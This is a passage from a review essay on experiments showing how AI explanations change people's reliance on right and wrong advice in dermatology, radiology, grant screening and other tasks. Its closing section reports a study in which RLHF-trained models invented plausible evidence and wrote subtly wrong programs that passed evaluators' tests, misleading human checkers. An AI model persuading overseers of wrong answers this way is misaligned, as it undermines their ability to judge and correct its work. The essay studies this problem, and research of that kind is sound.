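- **Text:** a few bullet points giving reasons for the diagnosis.

GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images, wrote the text. The researchers gave it the diagnosis from their own image model, right or wrong, and asked it to explain that diagnosis. GPT-4V had no access to how the image model worked, so its text might describe the skin correctly but could not be relied on to reflect how that model reached its diagnosis. The researchers also told GPT-4V to list only signs it was certain of, which they acknowledge may have made it sound more confident.

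Participants worked in one of two orders. In the human-first order, they answered before seeing the AI's output, as in the usual design. In the AI-first order, they answered after seeing the image and the AI's output together, then reconsidered with the output hidden.

### Lay people gained more and lost more with text

AI help raised lay people's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%, although copying the AI every time would have given 83.3%. Nearly all of the improvement was on harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11 points, meaning fewer false alarms. On melanomas, accuracy rose by half a point, which could be chance.

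The table shows how much accuracy changed with each kind of help. The last column gives the AI accuracy above which each explanation would help more than the prediction alone.

| Help | AI right | AI wrong | Average change | Beats bare prediction above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | – |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | 44% |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | 51% |
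| Text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | 58% |

Text produced the largest loss when the AI was wrong and still had the best average, because each person saw ten right predictions and only two wrong ones:

text: (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) ÷ 12 = 7.65

bare prediction: (10 × 8.6 − 2 × 14.6) ÷ 12 = 4.73

These match the reported averages of 7.7 and 4.8, apart from rounding.

Compared with the bare prediction, text added 4.8 points when the AI was right and took away another 6.5 when it was wrong. By the break-even rule, text is better only if the AI is right more than 6.5 ÷ (4.8 + 6.5) = 58% of the time. This threshold and the others in the last column come from applying the rule, with its usual assumptions, to the study's averages; Xu and colleagues don't report them.

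By the same calculation, these lay people would have done better without AI help if the AI had been right less than about 61% of the time, whichever explanation they saw.

The 58% figure is rough, because neither the extra gain from text (*p* = 0.18) nor the extra loss (*p* = 0.11) was statistically significant on its own, although their sum was (*p* = 0.03). So there is fair evidence that text pulled people further towards the AI's answer, as the amplification model of Khanna and colleagues predicts, but not that it did more harm than good at any particular accuracy.

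The paper also reports a significant extra loss of 4.8 points from text when the AI was wrong. This seems to be a mistake, because the supporting table gives a gain of 4.8 points, which is the size of the extra benefit when the AI was right.

### Vague explanations and true but misleading ones

Three dermatologists rated every heat map, text and set of similar images for correctness and informativeness. Xu and colleagues called an explanation low-quality if its average score on either was below three out of five. The dermatologists agreed with one another only moderately.

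When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, text still persuaded lay people in cases where a heat map did not. They improved by about 11 points more with text than with heat maps, and about nine points more than with similar images. When the explanations were good, the three types did not differ reliably.

In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT summary of the published version, Zewe goes further and reports that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing. The preprint's statistical model is consistent with this for right advice, where low-rated text was associated with about ten points more improvement than high-rated text. For wrong advice, the rating made a difference of only about one point.

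The preprint reports no test of the ten-point difference, and the researchers didn't assign text quality at random. Images that are hard to describe may also be hard for lay people to judge, which would leave them more room to improve. The evidence that people failed to mark down poor text is therefore stronger than the evidence that they preferred it.

Good explanations could also mislead people. When the AI was wrong, people did 12 points worse with high-rated text than with high-rated heat maps (*p* = 0.03). In one case, the AI mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, and the text pointed out that its two halves had different shapes. Participants had just learned to look for asymmetry, which is a real warning sign, but harmless moles can be asymmetrical too.

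Xu and colleagues found that the text rarely mentioned warning signs that were absent, but more often mentioned ones that were only partly present or hard to see. They suggest that naming a feature such as an irregular border leads people to see an ambiguous border as irregular. A heat map leaves people to work out what is wrong with the highlighted area.

When the AI was wrong, lay people's confidence also predicted their accuracy less well if they had seen text than if they had seen other kinds of help.

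### Did expertise protect the physicians?

The physicians put the right diagnosis first for 11.5% of images on their own and for about 33% with the AI's help. The share of images for which any of their three diagnoses was right rose from 16.1% to about 60%.

| Help | Gain in first diagnosis | Gain in any of three diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| Heat map | +21.6 | +48.8 |
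| Similar images | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| Text | +17.7 | +36.9 |

The bare prediction helped most with the first diagnosis, and text helped least on both measures. Zewe reports the same ranking from the published version. But the 8.1-point gap between text and the bare prediction could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −20.7 to 4.4).

When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by no more than about two points, whatever kind of help they received. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. According to Zewe's summary, Xu says that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the explanation against their training, whereas a lay person may use the same explanation to form an opinion.

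This is plausible, but the two groups did different tasks, and the physicians had much less accuracy to lose. Lay people chose between two answers and were right about 70% of the time. Physicians who were right 11.5% of the time could not have lost 21 percentage points. On an open question, a physician can also replace their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis, which is overreliance but leaves their score unchanged.

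The physicians also passed over a lot of good advice. Copying the AI would have given them the right first diagnosis for about 80% of the images of the four main conditions, but they got only 33% right. Their higher score when all three of their diagnoses were counted suggests that they often listed the AI's answer second or third. That caution is sensible, but being cautious about all advice would protect them from wrong advice even if they couldn't tell it from right advice.

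The two tasks were not comparable, so Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They report that the students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

Their main statistical test, however, uses a doubtful measure. They call a person deferential if they gave no right answers on the images the AI got wrong, but someone can do that without following the AI, just by not knowing the answers. By this measure, the share of deferential people was about seven percentage points higher among students than among physicians (*p* = 0.037).

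Suppose a physician sees two images that the AI got wrong, ignores the AI, and has an 11.5% chance of getting each image right. The chance of missing both is 0.885² = 78%. For a student with an 8% chance on each image, it is 0.92² = 85%. A small difference in knowledge could therefore produce the seven-point gap even if both groups trusted the AI equally.

The same problem affects another of the study's findings, that deferential people were less accurate before they saw the AI. Among lay people, the deferential group's initial accuracy was 65.8%, compared with 72.5% for everyone else. Xu and colleagues infer that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. That may be true, but people who know more are also more likely to correctly judge a case the AI got wrong, which takes them out of the deferential group.

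Other evidence on expertise is mixed. In the bird experiment by Morrison and colleagues, where everyone did the same task, experts were better than non-experts at keeping their own correct answers. But Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some earlier studies found that AI advice misled medical experts too.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the physicians' data. The statistical tables include an under-18 age group, so at least one person's details must be wrong. The researchers chose images so that the AI would be right about 79% of the time, but in their own tests its accuracy averaged only about 48% across the four main conditions.

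A physician using the unselected model would see far more errors. Xu and colleagues cite work by Groh and colleagues in which the gap in physicians' accuracy between light and dark skin widened with an AI that was right 47% of the time and narrowed with one that was right 84% of the time. In Xu and colleagues' own study, the gap narrowed from 4.6 to 2.9 points among physicians and from 3.3 to 1.7 among lay people.

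### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

Text explanations had a better result among radiologists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each, for a total of 2,020 assessments. The cases came from a teaching series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and each had a short description and one or two scans. The radiologists typed their diagnoses.

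One group worked without AI. The others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4:

- a short answer, with one diagnosis and little or no explanation
- a differential diagnosis, which listed five possible diseases in order of likelihood with a brief reason for each
- step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis

One patient had been blind in her right eye for years and now had a mass in that eye and others in her liver. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts inside the eye. The step-by-step output cited her long blindness as a clue that the disease had begun in the eye, and gave the right diagnosis. The differential diagnosis listed metastatic carcinoma first, suggested that the mass in the eye might have spread from elsewhere, and didn't include eye melanoma among its five possibilities.

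| Output | GPT-4's accuracy | Gain over no AI | Followed right diagnosis | Followed wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | +5.0 | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Differential diagnosis | 65% | +2.5 | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 | 91–94% | 30% |

(For the differential diagnosis, accuracy and following refer to the first disease on the list. The ranges cover outputs with correct and incorrect explanations. No wrong step-by-step diagnosis came with a correct explanation.)

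Only the radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning were significantly more accurate than those with no AI. They also scored 7.2 points higher than those shown the short answer (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points higher than those shown the differential diagnosis. The advantage over the short answer was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for differences in the radiologists' experience and skills (*p* = 0.08). GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups, so no format produced complementary performance.

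Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the model's reasoning helped radiologists catch its errors. This is true compared with seeing a differential diagnosis, but not compared with seeing a short answer. Radiologists followed 30% of wrong diagnoses when the model gave step-by-step reasoning and between 25% and 31% when it gave a short answer. They did follow right diagnoses more often with the step-by-step reasoning than with the short answer.

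Whether the explanation was correct seemed to matter little. Radiologists followed correct AI diagnoses 94% of the time when the step-by-step explanation was wrong and 91% when it was right. They may have had their own grounds for accepting the diagnosis, in which case they were right to ignore a bad explanation. But if they had been using the explanation to decide whether to trust the diagnosis, we would expect them to follow it less often when the explanation was wrong.

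Part of the benefit came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its diagnoses as well as its explanations, and it got 16 of the 20 cases right, compared with 15 when it gave a short answer. If radiologists follow a correct diagnosis 90% of the time, one more correct diagnosis in 20 could raise their average accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points.

The researchers tried to remove this effect in two ways. First, they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right, and step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage. Second, they looked only at cases where all three outputs were right or all three were wrong. In these cases, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. Radiologists scored 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with the short answer, 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 95.8% with the differential diagnosis.

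The percentages in this second check exactly fit a subset of eight of the 20 cases. The scores are so high that GPT-4 must have been right in nearly all of them, so the check provides almost no evidence about wrong advice. Spitzer and colleagues also point out that it excludes the cases where AI help made the most difference.

### Why a list of alternatives didn't help

Doctors learn to consider several diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too early. Yet when the first disease on GPT-4's list was wrong, radiologists chose it most of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that people stop considering other diagnoses because a list of five looks complete.

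Arguments for both sides reduced overreliance in the experiment by Si and colleagues, which seems to conflict with this result. Each claim in that experiment was either true or false, so one of the two arguments always supported the right answer. But GPT-4's list left out the right diagnosis in four of the seven cases where its first disease was wrong, so a radiologist who carefully compared the five options would still have been wrong in those four. In the other three, the right diagnosis came second.

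The AI was also wrong about a different number of cases in each format: five with the short answer, seven with the differential diagnosis and four with step-by-step reasoning. The extra errors in the differential diagnosis format may have been harder to spot, so the format may not account for the whole difference.

### Why text may have helped radiologists but not physicians

The results may conflict less than they appear to, because a small benefit from text would fit both studies. The physicians' data are compatible with anything from a 21-point loss to a four-point gain, and the radiologists' data with a gain of 0.3 to 14 points.

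The comparisons also differ. In the skin study, people who saw a text explanation received the same predictions as people who saw only the prediction, so any difference came from the explanation. In the radiology study, the explained diagnoses were also slightly better than those in the short answers, which averaged 63 words and sometimes included brief reasons.

The step-by-step explanations were longer, averaging 189 words, and worked through the patient's history and scan results. A radiologist could check much of this against the written case. The skin explanations were a few bullet points about what the image showed, and a physician who rarely recognised the disease may not have known whether those signs supported the diagnosis.

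The radiologists were also working in their own specialty and had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, while the physicians were working outside theirs and averaged six years. If this difference accounts for the results, the useful expertise is the ability to check the particular explanation, which a medical degree doesn't guarantee.

The results of *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* fit this account. Its 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations (*p* = 0.013). With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The averages combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so they don't show whether discernment improved.

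### Diagnosis before or after the AI's advice

Xu and colleagues recommend the human-first order because people who saw the AI first were more often deferential. Among lay people, the deferential share rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Among physicians, the largest rise was 19 percentage points, in the group that saw text. Columbia DBMI presents this as a weakness in the physicians' protection.

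The evidence for that is thin. With four kinds of help and two orders, there were about 19 physicians in each combination, so a difference of 19 percentage points is three or four people. The measure of deference also counts people who didn't know the answers.

Final accuracy was about the same in both orders, for lay people and physicians alike. This doesn't settle whether order matters, because the AI's output was still visible when people gave their final answer in the human-first order but had disappeared by then in the AI-first order.

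Making a diagnosis first was not enough to protect lay people, since the wrong explanation still changed many of their minds. The 21-point loss with text seems to come from the human-first order, because only people in that order gave an answer before seeing the AI.

Asking doctors to answer first may also make good advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions significantly improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards. The image-sorting data from Tejeda and colleagues are consistent with this. Whether doctors should answer first therefore depends on how often the AI is right.

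## Making explanations more or less persuasive

If people follow explained advice because the explanation persuades them, they should follow it more often when the explanation is more persuasive. Medical researchers call this kind of pattern a dose-response relation and treat it as evidence that a drug causes an effect. Most experiments so far compared only an explanation with no explanation, so they did not test explanations of differing persuasiveness.

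A full test would give everyone the same advice, randomly assign explanations with several levels of persuasiveness, and count separately how often people follow right and wrong advice. A field experiment on health proposals and a laboratory experiment on income and school results each did part of this.

### Screening proposals at MIT Solve

*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, a 2024 working paper by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, tested whether GPT-4 could help screen applications to MIT Solve, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology programme that funds social enterprises through yearly competitions. The programme's staff reject about half of the applications in a first screening, and they had begun to receive more than they could handle.

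The researchers randomly selected 48 of the 531 applications to a competition on health equity and recruited 228 people to screen them. Of these people, 72 were MIT Solve staff, reviewers or other affiliates, and 156 were students. Each person had two and a half minutes per application, and together they made 3,002 decisions.

The screeners applied five criteria. Three were mostly factual: whether the project had a prototype, addressed the competition's question and used technology. The other two required judgement: whether the application was complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to merit outside review. GPT-4 scored each proposal on every criterion and recommended rejection if any score fell below 75%. It recommended passing 20 of the 48 proposals.

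Each person worked under two of three conditions: no AI, GPT-4's advice alone, or its advice with a narrative explanation. The table shows how often their decisions matched that advice. People didn't see the advice in the no-AI condition, so those figures show how often they would have agreed with it anyway.

| GPT-4's advice | No AI | Bare advice | Advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
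| Reject on a factual criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on a judgement criterion | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| All proposals | 54% | 73% | 75% |

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the paper, reports that people with AI help were 19% more likely to agree with the AI. Judging by the table, this means 19 percentage points. That is the effect of having the AI's advice at all, and adding an explanation raised agreement by only about two more points.

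They also report that AI help raised agreement most when the AI recommended rejection. This is partly because people already agreed with most of its recommendations to pass. Advice without an explanation raised agreement with recommendations to pass from 78% to 88%, or 45% of the possible increase. It raised agreement with rejections from 38% to about 60%, or 35% of the possible increase.

The explanation itself made a clear difference only when GPT-4 rejected a proposal on a judgement criterion, where it raised agreement by about 12 points (*p* = 0.006). This fits the idea that explanations are most persuasive when people can't check them. A screener can look for a prototype in the application, but no single fact settles whether a proposal is good enough. The result comes from few proposals, perhaps 17 of the 48, judging by the averages.

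MIT Solve normally has two people screen each proposal separately and discuss it only if they disagree. If both see the same explanation, they are more likely to make the same mistake and so never discuss it. Take the proposals that GPT-4 rejected on a judgement criterion, and assume each is equally likely to be rejected by a screener. At the rates in the table, the chance that both people reject such a proposal is 6% without AI (0.24²), 19% with advice alone and 31% with advice and an explanation.

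Overall, AI help affected experts about as much as non-experts. But Lane and colleagues counted anyone affiliated with MIT Solve as an expert, so some experts may have had experience with its competitions without knowing much about health care.

### Did persuasive explanations cause the agreement?

In the 2025 paper, Lane and colleagues report that the explanations' persuasiveness and their consistency across the five criteria led people to agree with the AI. They suggest that people use a coherent story as a shortcut for judging the advice.

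This result is the closest the field experiment comes to a dose-response relation, but it is weaker evidence than the comparison between conditions because the researchers randomly assigned whether people saw an explanation, not how persuasive it was. GPT-4 may have written its most persuasive rejections for the weakest proposals, which people would have rejected even without an explanation.

Looking for consistency may also have been reasonable. GPT-4 assessed each criterion with a separate prompt, so five favourable assessments are somewhat better evidence than one. But the same model produced all five from the same application, so one misreading could have affected them all.

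### Scrutiny or lost oversight?

The 2024 and 2025 papers describe the same experiment but emphasise different things. The 2024 paper stresses that people who engaged more deeply sometimes scrutinised and overrode the AI. It recommends presenting the AI as a sounding board and training people in "AI interaction expertise", the skill of questioning and using AI output. The 2025 paper describes an "oversight paradox", in which explanations meant to strengthen human judgement make people rely on the AI more.

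The evidence for scrutiny came from mouse clicks, which the researchers recorded for everyone except the 20 MIT Solve staff. Over all the proposals, more clicks went with more rejections. Someone who clicked 2.7 times as often had 18% lower odds of passing a proposal. (The statistical model uses the logarithm of clicks, and one unit on that scale is a 2.7-fold increase.)

When GPT-4 rejected a proposal on a factual criterion and explained why, Lane and colleagues report the opposite pattern, with each 2.7-fold increase in clicks raising the odds of overriding the AI by 33%. But, like several figures in the headline experiment, this one comes from an interaction term (0.285), here relative to people without AI. If the relationship among those people was close to the overall one, −0.203, the net effect would be

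0.285 − 0.203 = 0.082

which is only about 9% higher odds. Clicks also don't reveal what someone was doing. A person who had already decided to override the AI might have clicked around for reasons to justify it.

For rejections on judgement criteria, more clicks were associated with more agreement when people saw advice without an explanation. The researchers found no such pattern when people also saw an explanation. They suggest that people without an explanation searched the proposal for the reason for the rejection, while people with one felt less need to look. This is plausible, but the time limit may also have contributed. Reading 200 words, roughly the length of one of GPT-4's explanations, takes most of a minute, which leaves less time for the proposal.

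The later emphasis has better support because the 12-point rise in agreement comes from a randomised comparison, whereas people chose how much to click. Even so, "lost oversight" describes only part of the results, because explanations did not measurably change agreement on factual criteria or on recommendations to pass.

### Comparing the screeners with a panel of experts

Agreeing with GPT-4 more often would help the screeners if its advice were good. Nobody knows which of the 48 projects will succeed, so Lane and colleagues compared the screeners' decisions with outside experts' opinions.

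Their conclusions have varied between versions, but no version reports that adding explanations improved on advice alone. In 2024, people given AI advice without explanations chose better proposals than both people given explanations and people without AI. In 2025, both groups with AI outperformed the group without it, and explanations didn't improve results further. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary from August 2026, describes a panel of four experts and again credits the improvement only to advice without explanations. It also calls all 228 screeners experienced, although most were students.

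Explanations seem to have changed the kind of mistake people made. According to Okoone, people with explanations passed fewer proposals that the panel would have rejected, but rejected substantially more that it would have passed. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a trade-press report, calls this pattern "asymmetric compliance" because people became especially willing to follow advice to reject.

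Some of those mistaken rejections depend on the 75% threshold. The researchers call it somewhat arbitrary and say they chose it to match MIT Solve's aim of screening out more than half of the applications. GPT-4 passed 42% of the proposals, while people without AI passed 68%. With a lower threshold, GPT-4 would have recommended fewer rejections, and people would have read fewer arguments for rejection.

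The panel is also an imperfect standard. If four experts favour conventional projects, a screener who passes an unusual one may be right and still count as wrong. The 2025 paper warns that explanations may lead people to reject unconventional ideas with high potential, but it relies on the experts' judgement of that potential. The researchers also gave GPT-4 examples of MIT Solve's past decisions, so its advice may reflect the organisation's usual preferences as well as the quality of a proposal.

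For a programme that funds new ideas, rejecting a good proposal in the first round may be a worse error than advancing a weak one, because nobody looks at the rejected proposal again. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?*, its own account of its AI screening, describes plans to consider filtering out weaker applications automatically while guarding against mistaken rejections. MIT Solve had also begun exploring the use of AI-written reasons in feedback to applicants, but did not yet feel ready to include them.

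### From a plain explanation to propaganda

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) varied the style of the explanation in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. They recruited 320 people online. Half used facts such as study time and absences to predict whether a student would pass a class. The other half used facts such as age, education and occupation to predict whether a person earned more than $108,000 a year. The cases were real and had known outcomes.

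GPT-4o gave the advice. On the larger set of cases from which the researchers drew, it was right about 67% to 69% of the time for students and 72% to 76% for incomes. One group in each task saw only its advice. For the other three groups, the researchers asked GPT-4o to explain its prediction in different ways:

- **Neutral:** with no instruction about style.
- **Mildly persuasive:** in "a persuasive style".
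- **Extremely persuasive:** in "a propaganda and logical fallacies style".

One case involved a 28-year-old executive who worked 28 hours a week and had made about $32,000 from investments. GPT-4o predicted that she earned more than the threshold. Its neutral explanation listed her occupation, education and investments, but also mentioned that she worked less than full-time. The extreme explanation opened with "Ladies and gentlemen" and described her as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph".

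The researchers used only cases where GPT-4o made the same prediction under all three instructions. This avoids a problem in the radiology experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, where asking for a different explanation also changed the advice. The three kinds of explanation were similar in length and reading level, but software that scores persuasive language confirmed that their styles differed.

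After six practice cases, each person judged 20 more and learned after each whether they had been right. Marusich and colleagues had predicted that more persuasive explanations would raise reliance, lower accuracy and worsen calibration.

| Explanation | Reliance compared with advice alone | People who beat the AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.0% |
| Neutral | Higher (*p* = 0.03) | 31.2% |
| Mildly persuasive | Higher, but not significantly (*p* < 0.09) | 22.5% |
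| Extremely persuasive | No significant difference | 23.8% |

Reliance differed between the groups (*p* = 0.03). It was clearly higher with neutral explanations than with none, but seemed to fall when the explanations became propaganda. The researchers suggest that people may not have found the extreme explanations convincing.

The propaganda was therefore probably no more persuasive than the plain explanation, judged by its effect on reliance. The experiment varied the style of the explanations, not how convincing readers found them. Exaggeration and bad logic may have made some readers suspicious, and the feedback after each case may have taught them to discount the rhetoric. Explanations that readers find more convincing might still have a larger effect. To test this, researchers could have a separate group rate how convincing the explanations are, then randomly assign more and less convincing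 explanations to both right and wrong advice.

Steyvers and colleagues found that confidence rose with longer explanations, but this too is only partial evidence of such a relation. Longer explanations differ from short ones in content as well as in how convincing they seem, and being confident in an answer isn't the same as following it.

Neither accuracy (*p* = 0.44) nor calibration differed measurably between the groups. These analyses were planned, but they could have missed a small gain in accuracy. By the formula behind the break-even rule, if the AI was right 70% of the time, an explanation that made people follow both right and wrong advice five points more often would raise accuracy by only two points. With 80 people per kind of explanation and 20 cases each, the difference between two groups would have a standard error of about 1.6 points from chance alone, so a two-point gain would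 usually go undetected.

### Discernment and response times

In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues then compared how often people followed right and wrong advice. They report the pattern without a statistical test.

People in every group followed right advice more often than wrong advice, and the gap was clearest among those who saw only the advice. With explanations, reliance on wrong advice rose as much as reliance on right advice, and in some cases more. This fits the amplification that Khanna and colleagues found among medical students. Discernment may also have fallen, but confirming that would require a test.

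The researchers also explored response times and found that people took much longer when they saw extremely persuasive explanations (overall *p* = 0.03). They regard this as a possible drawback when decisions are urgent. The times varied widely, so a minority of very slow responses may account for much of the difference.

Participants may have spent the extra time reading. Explanations appeared word by word, and timing began only after the last word appeared. Based on the delays the researchers describe, about 16 words appeared per second on average, so 150 words took around nine seconds. Most people read much more slowly than that and would still have been reading when timing began. A list of reasons is easy to skim, but readers have to search for the facts in a florid speech.

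Fewer people beat the AI's accuracy when they saw either persuasive style than when they saw neutral explanations or none. This comparison was also exploratory, and the differences could be due to chance.

GPT-4o was no longer a recent model when the study appeared. The researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the scores for persuasive language followed a similar pattern across the three styles. They didn't test the newer models' explanations on people.

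### Adding support to the same advice

Another way to vary an explanation's persuasiveness is to show more supporting material beside the same advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 participants looked at photographs and specifications of used cars and judged whether each car was reasonably priced or overpriced. Three car experts had set the right answers, and GPT-5.1's advice was right 75% of the time.

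A second group also saw a narrative explanation. A third saw two extra assessments by GPT-5.1, one based only on the photographs and the other only on the specifications. A fourth saw the extra assessments and explanations of all the advice.

| Shown with the advice | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 points |
| Separate assessments | 72.1% | 63.6% | 8.5 points |
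| Explanation | 71.9% | 60.0% | 11.9 points |
| Both | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 points |

People followed the advice most often when they saw the most supporting material, whether the advice was right or wrong. Their discernment was almost the same as when they saw no support. This looks more like a dose-response relation than the propaganda results do, although it concerns the amount of support rather than how convincing a single explanation is.

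Averaged over people with and without the separate assessments, explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6% (*p* = 0.007). The share of wrong advice that they rejected fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a drop that could easily be due to chance. The two effects did not differ measurably, so the results don't show that explanations affect only how people respond to right advice. With only four pieces of wrong advice per person, the data can't rule out a moderate rise in overreliance.

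The experiment also tested the role of consistency more directly than the MIT Solve study could. The researchers chose the cars so that GPT-5.1's main advice was right 75% of the time whether or not its separate assessments agreed. Agreement therefore gave no information about whether to trust the advice.

People still treated agreement between the separate assessments as confirmation. When the assessments agreed, showing them raised the share of right advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, and the share of wrong advice they followed from 62.5% to 75.0%. When the assessments disagreed, showing them had almost no effect. Because the researchers randomly assigned who saw the assessments, this is good evidence that visible consistency itself can make people follow advice. The result supports the mechanism Lane and colleagues proposed, though the task involved a different kind of consistency.

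### Visual puzzles and law questions

Explanations can also raise confidence without changing people's answers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 master's students puzzles that involved finding the missing panel in a grid of shapes. The students answered first alone, then after seeing the AI's advice, and again after seeing an explanation, either a narrative or a heat map.

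| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the advice | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The advice improved accuracy but not confidence. The explanation then produced a small but statistically significant rise in confidence (*p* = 0.010) and no detectable improvement in accuracy. With so few students, the experiment could have missed a modest change in accuracy in either direction.

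A second experiment, with 100 students, found no significant differences in accuracy between advice alone, narrative explanations, heat maps and probabilities. When the AI was wrong, students who saw narrative explanations found the right answer 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities, but this difference was not significant either, and the groups had received different sets of puzzles.

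On law-exam questions, however, explanations helped a great deal. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students ten questions each, with advice from ChatGPT-5, and chose the questions so that the advice was right on six and wrong on four.

| Shown with the advice | Followed when right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
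| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations made students more likely to follow correct advice and to find the right answer when the advice was wrong. If the explanations had only made the advice more persuasive, students would have found fewer right answers when it was wrong. Students given these explanations were the only group to exceed the AI's 60% accuracy.

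The result needs to be replicated, because each group had only 20 students and the figures for wrong advice come from four questions. The paper also reports identical test statistics for accuracy and for finding the right answer after wrong advice, so at least one of them is probably a copying error.

A likely reason for the benefit is that the explanations covered all four options, not just the recommended one. Cohen and colleagues had asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two about each option and how it related to the question, and showed students the unedited output. Students could therefore compare the options even when the AI had recommended the wrong one. The expert explanations, taken from the law-exam experiment by Bansal and colleagues, each argued for a particular answer. Comparing one-option and four-option explanations written by the same model would show whether covering all the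 options caused the benefit.

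## Answers trained on human approval

The way developers train language models can make them persuasive about wrong answers, even if no one intends it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Developers then train the first model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Raters can't always tell whether an answer is right, so a model can raise its score by sounding right more often, even if it isn't right more often. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls positive human feedback a flawed proxy for beneficial behaviour.

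The earlier formula for reliance also describes this reward, with *p* still the model's accuracy but *r* and *w* now the shares of right and wrong answers that raters approve:

approval = *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *w*

Suppose a model is right half the time, and raters approve 70% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. If its accuracy rises by 10 points, approval rises by only 2 points, which is 10% of the raters' discernment (*r* − *w*). If the model instead gets raters to approve 60% of its wrong answers, approval rises by 5 points. When raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones at all, higher accuracy doesn't increase approval.

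### Evaluators before and after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's errors harder to catch. They compared two models before and after RLHF, each with about seven billion parameters, which was small even in 2024.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write tests and run it. They didn't know which version of the model had produced the output.

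The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models. One was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models, and the other on people's judgements of arguments in a similar reading task. For programming, the model received a reward if its program passed the two easiest available tests. This rule imitated evaluators in a pilot, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

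| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted | Evaluators' error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Reading, similar task | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

(The column on wrong answers covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.)

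The models' true accuracy barely changed. With the Chatbot Arena reward it fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the experiment.

If about half of the reading answers were right both before and after training, discernment equals 1 minus twice the error rate. By this estimate, discernment fell from about 18 points to 4 with the Chatbot Arena reward, and from 14 points to −17, worse than random guessing, with the other reward.

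Evaluators made more errors after the model was trained, even though they spent at least as much time checking its work. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The increase was widespread, with at least 71% of evaluators making more errors in each of the three comparisons.

Wen and colleagues then compared the wrong answers from the two versions of the reading model. Both versions made up evidence, but the untrained version's evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, while the trained version gave plausible statistics and picked out passages that seemed to support its answer. The trained version also argued more consistently, whereas the untrained version sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Training had therefore removed some of the contradictions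 that helped people catch a chatbot's errors in the experiments by Kim and colleagues.

The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators usually looked for. One of them passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set.

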